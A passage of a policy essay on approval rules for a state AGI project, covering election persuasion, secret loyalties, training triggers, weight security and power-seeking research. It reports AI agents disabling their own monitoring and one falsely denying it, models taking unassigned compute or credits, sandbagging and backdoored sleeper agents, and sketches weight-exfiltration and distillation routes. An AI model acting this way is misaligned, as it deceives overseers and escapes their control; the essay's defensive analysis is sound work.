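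The housing secretary, Scott Turner, said the banner was "just about letting the American people know what's going on", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats*. His defence is weak, since people can learn which offices are closed without reading about the "Radical Left". But the messages didn't mention an election, so they arguably weren't directed at one.

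Nobody could settle the question quickly because the shutdown had sent home the staff who handle Hatch Act complaints and closed the board that hears the cases (Cronkite News, 2025). Almost a year later, the Office of Special Counsel decided not to discipline the agencies, although it warned them against "derogatory" messages (Newhouse, *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*, 2026). A month earlier, it had sought penalties for two federal employees (Office of Special Counsel, *OSC Files Disciplinary Action Complaints Against Two Federal Employees*, 2026).

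The office was hardly independent by then. Earlier in 2025 the administration had removed the office's Senate-confirmed head, Hampton Dellinger, before his five-year term ended, according to a news report reposted by Portside. When Garcia (2025), a Democratic congressman, asked for an investigation, he had to address his request to Jamieson Greer, who was running the office while also serving as the president's trade representative.

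Airports were a better check. Common Cause reported that many refused to show a Department of Homeland Security video that blamed Democrats. Most large American airports belong to local or regional authorities, so the president couldn't dismiss the people who refused. A government with an AGI that could send the same message to every phone in the country wouldn't need the airports, so an approval rule would have to replace the check they provided.

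### Two experiments on persuasion

Conversation with an AI may be much more effective propaganda than a banner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

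The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it provides. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached to beat it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. But the effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

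*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found covert persuasion far less effective. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks for users to get used to it, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds. A third group's AI never tried to persuade them.

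Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw an argument. The arguments were also short, so even the people who saw one changed their minds only slightly. Users also rated the chatbot as a little more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

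A government might be better placed to influence people's politics than the chatbot in the experiment. Someone who dislikes a company's chatbot can switch to another, but someone who needs unemployment benefit has to use the state's system. Conversations about benefits are already about money and work, so each one would offer an opening for political persuasion. The experiment is therefore less reassuring about a state that replaces its benefits offices with a chatbot than about a company that secretly changes its own.

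The results also show why disclosure isn't enough. In this experiment, open propaganda was about ten times as powerful as covert propaganda, which the law treats as especially bad. If a state only had to label its chatbot, it could legally use the more effective method on anyone willing to talk to it. A state AGI should therefore not argue for a party or candidate, even openly. Persuasion about a disputed policy is a harder case, because governments have good reasons to explain their laws and encourage vaccination. Several approvers, including some from the opposition, could review the instructions for such a campaign before it starts.

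### Why measured effect is a poor trigger here

A use of AGI that shifts the vote by one percentage point can change who wins a close election. In 2020, less than one point separated the presidential candidates in each of Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, and moving one voter in a hundred to the other side changes the gap by two points. If a state required approval only for uses that shift the vote by more than two points, the covert campaign would not need approval, because its estimated effect was one point.

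Such a small effect is also hard to measure. The one-point estimate came from 2,566 people, and its margin of error ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. A similar experiment would need about 37,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point effect, and its results would probably arrive after the vote. It would also need a comparison group that the AI had left alone, which a government trying to win an election has no reason to provide.

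A threshold would also apply to harmless uses, because an honest conversation about a vaccine might change far more minds than a covert campaign for the president.

A system's instructions are easier to check than its effect on voters. Someone usually has to change a system's prompt or training to make it favour one side, and a project can require approval for that change without estimating how many votes it would win. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for a political shift. Forethought proposes that the document describing a model's behaviour should contain no provision for subtly influencing users, and that users should always be able to read it. Such a document would also help against bias introduced in training, provided that auditors test the model and don't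 simply trust the document.

### Running an election

Some electoral and partisan uses should be banned outright, since no approver should be able to permit a false vote count. Anthropic's published rules for its model Claude forbid voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about how to vote. A state AGI project could adopt the same prohibitions.

But a complete ban on AI in elections would be a mistake, because officials need help to find errors and defend their computers. Suppose an AGI checks a roll of 10 million voters and flags 1% of them as duplicates. If 3% of those flags are wrong, 3,000 people could lose their registration, which might decide a close race. Representatives of rival parties should approve the method before anyone removes a name, because they have a strong incentive to check whether the mistakes fall mainly on their own voters. If they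 can't agree, the previous procedure should stay in place. Federal law already bars states from systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election, and a rule for AGI could keep that limit.

Rival parties sometimes share an interest, such as drawing districts that protect all their sitting members. At least one approver should therefore be a judge or an election official who belongs to neither side.

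### Strategy for a leader

Planning is the hardest class to define because politics is part of governing. Asking how to get a bill through the Senate is part of a president's job, while asking how to win Senate seats is campaigning, and many questions fall between the two. The Department of Education once paid for an analysis of news coverage that included whether stories portrayed the Republican Party as committed to education. GAO objected to that part because it could see only a partisan use for it. An AGI could produce such an analysis every day without a contract.

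Partisan planning can also look like administration. CREW, a Washington ethics group, alleges in its complaint *Trump administration's politicized federal grant decisions violate the Hatch Act* that officials cancelled grants to states because of their politics. An official could ask an AGI to rank grants by "value for money" while choosing criteria that put states run by the other party last.

Forethought would limit a government's AI to the official purposes of the institution using it, which rules out uses for the private or political benefit of a person or party. Because that rule may be hard to enforce, Forethought also wants strategic and persuasive abilities to be public wherever possible. If they are too dangerous to make public, trusted people from several parties should have the same access as the head of state, or at least be able to monitor how the government uses them. With equal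 access, nobody has to decide which questions are partisan. But equal access has to include computing power, because a president with a million copies of a model would still have a huge advantage over an opposition with ten.

A president could fairly object that rivals would read the government's plans for a trade negotiation. A small committee with members from each main party could review such records in secret, as the congressional intelligence committees do with other sensitive material.

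The model itself might also refuse. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, Claude should not help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, under Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The January 2026 version suggests asking whether someone is gaining power through a process widely seen as fair, whether they remain accountable to courts and elections, and whether they are acting openly. These questions would also help human approvers catch a leader who wins votes by secretly misusing a benefits system.

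But the people who train the model determine how reliably it refuses. A critique in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape the model lies. In a state AGI project, that power would lie with the government, which could rewrite the document before an election. Forethought also warns against training a model to defer completely to its authors' intentions, or to a committee that interprets the rules, because either group could then use the model to take power. It would be safer for the model to pause when a request seems partisan and refer it to the approvers.

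### Messages just before a vote

Most public communication should need only disclosure, because no panel could read every letter about a pension. The riskier messages can be identified by when they are sent, so no one has to judge their purpose. Members of Congress already can't send postage-free mass mailings in the 60 days before an election in which they are candidates. A similar rule could require approval for any unsolicited mass message that a state AGI sends shortly before an election.

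Such a rule would have covered television advertisements that began airing on September 23, 2026, 41 days before the midterm elections. One showed images of President Trump while a choir sang "love me", according to CREW's *Trump's taxpayer-funded propaganda ads violate multiple federal laws*. The advertisements weren't covert, since they ended with a statement that the US government had paid for them, and the White House called them public service announcements. CREW reported cost estimates of $1.4 million to $20 million. An AGI could write a different version for every household at very little cost.

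A rule that applied only shortly before an election would have missed the shutdown banners, which appeared 13 months before the midterms. Outside that period, a project could forbid the AGI to name a party or candidate in official messages unless the name is necessary, as in a list of election results. The pre-election rule would need an exception for emergencies, so that a flood warning could go out at once and the approvers could check afterwards that it contained only a warning.

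## When should training, changing or copying the system need approval?

Rules on force, surveillance and elections constrain an AGI only while it runs on machines the project controls and behaves as its developers intended. An official can avoid every other approval requirement by training a new model without those rules, removing them from the current model or taking a copy elsewhere. Several proposals therefore put training and copying first, even though neither hurts anyone directly.

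### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to secretly serve one person or a small group. Forethought compares such a model to a human spy. The model would act as if it put the law and the public first, and would help that person or group only when it could do so unnoticed. All the copies a project runs share the same weights, so compromising one model could compromise millions of AI workers.

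Researchers have already built models with simple hidden behaviours. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still behave differently when a particular signal appears, though the behaviour was much simpler than a plot to seize power.

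A secret loyalty could also spread from one model to the next. In Forethought's main scenario, the head of an AI project replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. No other human learns of the order, and the leader has to give it only once because each generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually the military buys robots that run on one of these models.

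An order to insert a secret loyalty into a model might be legal. Forethought imagines a company that trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would reduce productivity. The AI would insert a secret loyalty if its managers asked, because no law forbids it. A state AGI project therefore needs its own explicit ban on secret loyalties in any model it uses, and the approval rule should make that ban harder to break.

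Requiring several people to approve a training run is not enough, because they can approve it without knowing what is in the data. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. The approvers should see the results before they vote, and the auditors should not rely on tools written by the model they are auditing.

Repeated audits add less protection when they all use the same method. Suppose each audit has a 60% chance of finding a secret loyalty. If the audits of three successive generations are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. But if all three use the same method, and the 40% chance of a miss is the chance that the loyalty is of a kind the method can't detect, the second and third audits add nothing and the chance stays at 40%. Giving each audit to a different team with different methods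 would be better.

### Compute, capability or stage

A project trains models constantly, and most are small experiments that nobody will ever use. The approval rule therefore needs to pick out the training that matters, which it could do by the size of the training run, the abilities of the resulting model or the stage of the project.

Size is the easiest to measure in advance. Planners know how many chips a training run will use and for how long, so they can work out its compute, the total number of operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about plans to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

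A fixed compute limit goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose new algorithms achieve the same result with a third of the compute. A run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations would then produce a model as capable as one from an older run of 1.2 × 10²⁶, but it would be below the limit. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers "effective compute", which also counts gains in efficiency and would put the new run above the limit. But someone has to estimate those gains, and the people best able to do so work for the project.

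Compute is also a poor guide to whether a training run could add a secret loyalty. Developers could add one by fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new examples), which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute.

A capability trigger would instead depend on what the model can do. The most relevant ability is automating AI research, because a model that can do this could build its successor with few people watching. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so this trigger comes too late to stop the training run that produced them. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a model may recognize when it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

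Project stages are harder to argue about. The four votes in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan come before and after the main training run, before internal use, and before the model gets more access. The vote after the main run helps guard against secret loyalties, because developers could insert one during the later training that adds safety features and specialised skills. But every small experiment has stages too, and the Board couldn't vote on thousands of experiments.

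The three triggers work best together. The project can use compute to determine which runs need a vote, and the stages to determine when the vote takes place. Forethought has proposed that the number of sign-offs should rise with the compute used, so a modest experiment might need one and the project's largest run several. A measured jump in research ability could then require more approvers before anyone uses the model. Any training that changes a model already in use, or about to go into use, should also need approval, however little compute it uses, because someone could add a secret loyalty at the end.

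### What the companies' thresholds do

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and how they will respond. In September 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI repeated its tests every time effective compute doubled, Anthropic when it quadrupled and Google DeepMind when it grew sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI would have tested at least six times, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. These intervals determined when a company had to test a model, but did not require several independent people to consent.

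The frameworks also listed abilities that would lead to stricter safeguards or a halt, but defined many of them vaguely. Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would move a model to its fourth safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use, but not the scores at which it would act.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff on a state project report to its leaders at regular intervals, each time effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests setting the level that requires a report well below the level that requires a pause, so that the leaders have time to prepare.

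Anthropic said this autumn that it now meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

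This creates a problem for any trigger with a single cut-off. Once a project passes the cut-off, every later model will probably be above it too, so the trigger no longer separates a small improvement from a very dangerous one. A state project could instead require a new vote each time the speed of research doubles, which would fit Hastings-Woodhouse's recommendation that oversight should increase with acceleration.

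### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a five-part law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without human help. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says may grow. The Straits Times suggests that the shorter period reflects pressure from investors and competitors.

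A simple calculation shows when the wait would matter. Suppose the next model takes 180 days of research at the current speed, and the newest model would make research *s* times as fast. If the project has to wait *w* days before using the newest model, it works at the old speed during the wait and at the new speed afterwards. The total time in days is:

T = w + (180 − w) / s

| Waiting period | Total if research becomes twice as fast | Total if research becomes ten times as fast |
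|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

At roughly the speed-up that METR found, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add only a week, and a 90-day wait would add about six weeks. But if research became ten times as fast, the 90-day wait would make each generation take more than five times as long as it would with no wait. The delay is therefore a mild burden now but would become a strong restraint as research sped up, which seems appropriate.

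But a waiting period ends without anyone's approval, so a leader who wants to misuse the next model can just wait it out. The War Powers Resolution has a better default, since a president must eventually stop fighting unless Congress authorizes the war. A state project could combine the two by giving approvers the 60 to 90 days to examine the new model and keeping it out of research until they consent.

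Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks of AI very small. This matters for the waiting period because extra time is useful only if people know how to check whether a model is safe. Until they do, the approvers should be able to keep refusing.

The strongest argument against a long wait is that another country might not accept one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the tenfold case, a 90-day wait adds 81 days to each generation, which is almost half a six-month lead. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, and he hopes export controls and talks with China will allow a slower pace. A government facing a rival that close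 would be tempted to waive the wait, so waiving it should need the same approvals as ending it early.

### The bills before Congress

Two proposals in Congress would turn parts of this into law. On November 19, two House Democrats and a House Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December.

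*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

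The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months (about 540 days), long enough for four generations of models even at the slowest pace in the table above.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

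Release is the wrong point at which to require a licence for a state AGI project, because the government might use its best model internally for years without ever releasing it. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would be far more relevant. But both proposals were written for private companies and rely on a regulator in the Commerce Department. In a state project, the president's own commerce secretary would be checking the president's model, so the project would also need an approver whom the president can't dismiss, such as a judge or a committee of Congress.

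### Changing a model that is already in use

Approval for a finished model means little if someone can change the model the next day. There are at least five ways to do so, and only fine-tuning alters the weights:

- **Fine-tuning** could make the model more willing to obey one official.
- **Memory**, the notes that a system keeps from earlier sessions, could gradually fill with a leader's preferences and instructions.
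- **Tools** let a model act, for example by sending messages or running programs. A model that can only write advice becomes much more dangerous with control of a payment system.
- **Permissions** determine which records and machines the model can reach.
- **Monitoring settings** determine what people will notice. Turning off a log doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it does change what someone can do with the model unobserved.

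A rule that counts only new weights as a change would therefore miss most of the list. Hastings-Woodhouse requires a vote before a model gets more access, which covers permissions and probably tools but may not cover memory or monitoring.

If approval applies to a particular model, a project that updates its model every day would need 365 votes a year. It might avoid them by calling each update a minor revision. Suppose each update raises the model's score on a hacking test by 1%. No single update looks important, but after 70 days the score has doubled, and the approvers have agreed only to the original model.

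Comparing each update with the last version the approvers examined would be safer. They could set a limit of, say, a 10% improvement on any listed ability. At 1% a day, the model would reach that limit on the tenth day, and the project would have to stop updating it until the approvers agreed to a new baseline. The project should apply the same method to behaviour, by regularly asking the model a fixed set of questions about illegal orders and partisan requests. Some of the questions should be secret, because developers could train the model to answer the ones they know correctly.

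Small changes to memory are harder to handle because a useful assistant has to remember things. Approvers could allow a system to remember facts about its work but forbid any stored instruction that changes whom it obeys. A project could also occasionally clear the memory and check whether the system behaves differently without it.

Monitoring needs the strictest protection. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that on October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

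A rule requiring approval only when someone asks to change the monitoring would have helped little, because the instructions were routine. The monitoring settings have to stay locked until several people enter their own codes, so that no agent or single employee can change them. The Google contract framework requires its review body's approval for such changes, but a written requirement wouldn't stop an agent that already has the necessary permissions. The false denial is a reason to keep the logs on a separate system that the agents can't edit, because people can't rely on an agent's own account of its actions.

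### Keeping the weights in one place

Unlike stealing a warhead, copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the project may not notice the theft for months. By then the thief could have removed the safeguards and made more copies, all beyond the approvers' control.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is a good starting point. Two custodians could each hold part of the key that unlocks the weights, so that neither can copy them alone. But two custodians who work for the same official offer little protection if that official orders the copy. Forethought wants a project's security to hold even against its own senior executives, which in a state project would have to include ministers and the head of state. Someone outside their control should therefore hold at least one part of the key.

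The keys are useless if someone can bypass them. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Parekh adds that Anthropic's own models found a large share of them. The company also keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. A government would have more resources than most companies to secure its systems. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign states without government help.

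Limits on outgoing data provide a second barrier, because model files are large. Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the project lets no more than 10 gigabytes leave each day. A thief could take the whole model in 200 days without exceeding the limit. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size first would reduce the model's quality somewhat but shorten the theft to 50 days.

A daily cap therefore needs a cumulative cap as well. With a cap of 100 gigabytes a year, the transfer would stop on the tenth day, when the thief had 5% of the uncompressed file. Raising the cap would require several approvals.

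This limit is difficult to apply because a busy AGI legitimately sends out a lot of data. The project in the earlier example completes 24 million tasks a day. If each answer is about 6 kilobytes, or roughly 1,000 words, the answers add up to 144 gigabytes a day, and the project would reach its annual limit within the first day. A thief could also hide pieces of the weights among those answers.

One solution is to count ordinary answers separately, by recipient. Nobody can read 10 gigabytes of text in a day, since that is well over a billion words. A daily limit of 10 megabytes per person would still allow more than 1.5 million words, but one person would need almost 550 years to take out a 2-terabyte model. A thousand people working together could do it in 200 days, so the project should also look for groups of accounts that keep reaching their limits. Software that uses the AGI's answers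 may need much more data, so its connections to the AGI should have their own limits and approvals.

### What counts as a transfer?

The approval rule should apply when the weights leave the area where the project's controls work, or when someone gains much the same power without the weights. Requiring approval for all copying would be too broad, because a project copies the weights every time it starts the model on another machine, and a project running a million copies would do this constantly.

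Distillation, which means training a second model on the first model's answers so that it learns many of the same abilities, is one way to do that. The second model is usually weaker, but training it doesn't require the original weights. A million answers of 6 kilobytes each total 6 gigabytes, less than one day's allowance in the example above. Data limits designed to protect the weights won't prevent distillation, so a project should require approval before anyone uses its model's answers to train another capable model.

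Sharing the weights with even a close ally is a transfer. The ally's leaders could use the model at home without any of the first country's approval triggers, or, in return for the weights, run a request that the first country's approvers had refused. MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founding countries would reduce these risks, because no country could decrypt the weights alone.

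Giving an ally remote access is safer than giving it a copy, because the ally sends requests to machines that the project controls, and the project can log the requests, refuse them or end the access. That makes remote access more like deployment than transfer, unless the ally can also fine-tune the model or turn off its safeguards. An ally's requests should be subject to the same approval triggers as requests from the project's own government. Otherwise, officials could avoid those triggers by asking a foreign colleague to make the requests for them.

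| Action | Can the recipient escape the project's controls? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the model on another machine in the secure area | No | Log it |
| Sending the weights to an ally or a second project | Yes | Approval for each transfer |
| Training another capable model on the answers | Yes, usually with a weaker model | Approval before training |
| Remote access with all safeguards on | No | One approval for each ally, with the usual triggers for requests |
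| Remote access with fine-tuning or safeguards off | To a large extent | Same approval as sending the weights |

### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers need to do many of the things on these lists. To test whether an audit can detect a secret loyalty, they have to train a model that has one, as Hubinger and colleagues did on a small scale. They also remove a model's safeguards to see how much harm it could do, turn off monitoring in a test to see whether the model behaves worse, and share models with outside experts. If each experiment had to wait for a panel's approval, the project might learn about a dangerous flaw months later. Researchers might also stop proposing the experiments that look worst in an application, which are often the most informative.

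Anthropic's own waiting period has an exemption for this reason. During the 14 days, Parekh explains, staff can use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research that aims to make future models more capable. The exemption makes sense for a company that wants its best model to look for flaws immediately. But the same work can often serve both aims. A better way to make a model follow instructions could make it safer, more useful and more obedient to a dictator. The FBI's mislabelled searches suggest that people who want an exemption may wrongly claim it if they also decide whether they qualify.

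A state project could base the exemption on an experiment's conditions rather than its stated purpose. Researchers could go ahead without a panel's approval if they use a small model on an isolated cluster with no connection to real systems, keep full logs, and delete the altered weights when they finish. Even an experiment that deliberately creates a secret loyalty would qualify, because the altered model could never reach a ministry or a robot. Moving any altered model out of the cluster would need the full set of approvals.

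Some research only works on the most capable model. A few independent reviewers could be on call to answer requests for such research within a day, and one of them could come from a rival safety team that has a reason to look for mistakes. Urgent steps that make the system safer should need no prior approval. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff order a halt to a training run. The person who carries out the order would not work with the model, so the model could not talk them out of it. She accepts that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but a false alarm would stop training for about an hour before senior staff reviewed it.

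## When does gaining money, computing power or influence need approval?

A leader who can't retrain or copy an AGI can still use the approved model to gain money, computing power and influence. Governments and companies seek these for ordinary reasons, but all three are useful for almost any later plan, so acquiring them could be a trigger for requiring approval. An official who intends to take power can lie about the purpose of each request but will probably still need servers, cash and loyal people. Approvers who watch for a buildup of these might notice that the official is planning something, even if they can't tell what.

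*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple mathematical version of this idea. If an agent gains new options with no downside and keeps all its old ones, the best result it can expect cannot get worse, because it can ignore the new ones. In practice, acquiring more resources takes time and can provoke rivals, so it doesn't always help.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that something can be useful for many goals without an agent pursuing it by any means necessary. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and the rule of law. This is a good objection to predicting that AI systems will seize power simply because power is useful. It matters less for an approval trigger, which only requires that people or systems with dangerous plans tend to need resources. But most people who want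 resources have no such plan, so a low limit would cause many false alarms.

### Acquisition by the system, the project or an official

An AGI might acquire resources for itself, for example by taking extra computing power to finish a task. Two recent tests suggest that this happens, but not often. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models act as system administrators and checked whether they went beyond the minimum access and resources each task needed. After correcting for errors by the AI judge, it found power-seeking in 0% to about 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Part of the highest figure came from a model starting tasks nobody had assigned yet, which looks more like confusion than power-seeking. Each task was also limited to 25 turns, which left the models little time to accumulate anything.

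In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model could take cloud credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could run a job on an account that had more computing power but that nobody had assigned to it. The models took shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would work, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points.

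That increase is a warning for designers of approval rules, because a refusal from the approvers also blocks the official route. The project should therefore lock accounts and budgets, as it would its monitoring settings. Within those locks, it is sensible to require approval for anything beyond the minimum a task needs, since the AGI can ask for more.

Acquisitions by the project are harder to judge, because a growing project has good reasons to buy chips and data centres. The approvers could limit its total holdings. An official might also use the AGI for private gain, such as by having it trade shares for a personal account or steer contracts to a friend's company. Forethought's proposal to restrict the AGI to official purposes would prohibit this.

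### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Limits on money and chips would be easier to set if there were a common measure of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define one as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal as a reward function, R, which gives every state of the world a score. The power of an agent in state *s* is then:

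POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent could collect from that state on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average score. If it can settle in whichever of two states is better for its goal, its power is 2/3, and with a choice of nine it is 9/10. Each extra option adds less power than the one before.

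The result depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to be switched off, an agent that has been switched off has the most power possible. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that, in many environments, keeping options open still gives more power under most ways of choosing the goals. But *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves that no such measure can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. A project with more cash and fewer chips may be more or less powerful than its rival, depending on what each wants to do. Tarsney thinks the idea that agents pursue power by default predicts more when an agent could get close to absolute power. A state project should therefore set separate limits for money and computing power, and be most confident in its judgments about very large gains.

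### The attainable utility penalty

A related measure tests whether a particular action changes an agent's power. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed training an AI system with a penalty for such changes, which they called attainable utility preservation. The version in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, is:

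adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. There are *n* test goals, which need not resemble the real task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the agent could get on test goal *i* if it took the action and then pursued only that goal. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The vertical bars make losses count as much as gains, and Σ adds up the changes for all the goals. λ sets how harsh the penalty is.

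For instance, suppose an AGI proposes buying a data centre, and we score three test goals from 0 to 100.

| Test goal | Best score after doing nothing | Best score after the purchase | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast floods | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Develop a vaccine | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Repair bridges | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The average change is 15. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 7.5, so the purchase is worthwhile only if it improves the main task by more than 7.5 points. A rule could instead require approval when the average exceeds a limit, such as 10. If the loss on bridges cancelled out some of the gains, the average would be only 8.3 and the purchase would not need approval.

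A system that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue its goals, and a penalty for losses alone would not cover this gain. That is a reason to count gains too, even though people usually want a more capable assistant.

The penalty works fairly well in simple games. In one game, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's agent earned 98% of an ordinary agent's reward while causing just over half as many side effects. A much harsher penalty made the agent stop moving. Nobody can calculate the best attainable score for every goal in a real economy, so a state project couldn't use the formula directly and would learn more from the mistakes the research uncovered.

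### What to compare with

The most important mistake concerns the baseline, the situation an action is compared with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) examined three baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

Comparing the world with its starting state counts all later changes against the agent, even those it didn't cause. In one test game, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because an eaten dish can't be restored. Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted avoids this problem but encourages the agent to undo its own work. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then puts it back to be smashed. The third baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. This removes both incentives, but the effects of earlier actions become part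 of the baseline.

An approval rule that considers each step separately has a serious flaw, because a project can make a large gain in small steps without approval. Suppose a project needs approval for any step that increases its holdings by more than 1%, and it takes 200 steps of 0.5% each. No step needs approval, but the holdings grow by a factor of 1.005²⁰⁰, or about 2.7. A penalty during training would at least apply slightly to every step, whereas the approval threshold applies to none of them. As with small updates to a model, the solution is to compare the holdings with the level the approvers last examined. If the limit were 10% above that level, the project would need approval on the 20th step.

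Delayed effects cause a similar problem. In an example from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. The penalty for disabling it on the first step is only 1, because the agent could still disable it after one idle step. The penalty would be 250, at the discount rate they used, if disabling the switch were compared with being switched off. A state project should therefore count a contract for chips that arrive in two years as a gain in computing power on the day someone signs it.

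Comparing an action with doing nothing isn't always safe either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing could cause a crash. If an AGI runs the power grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout, so even routine work would look like an enormous gain in power.

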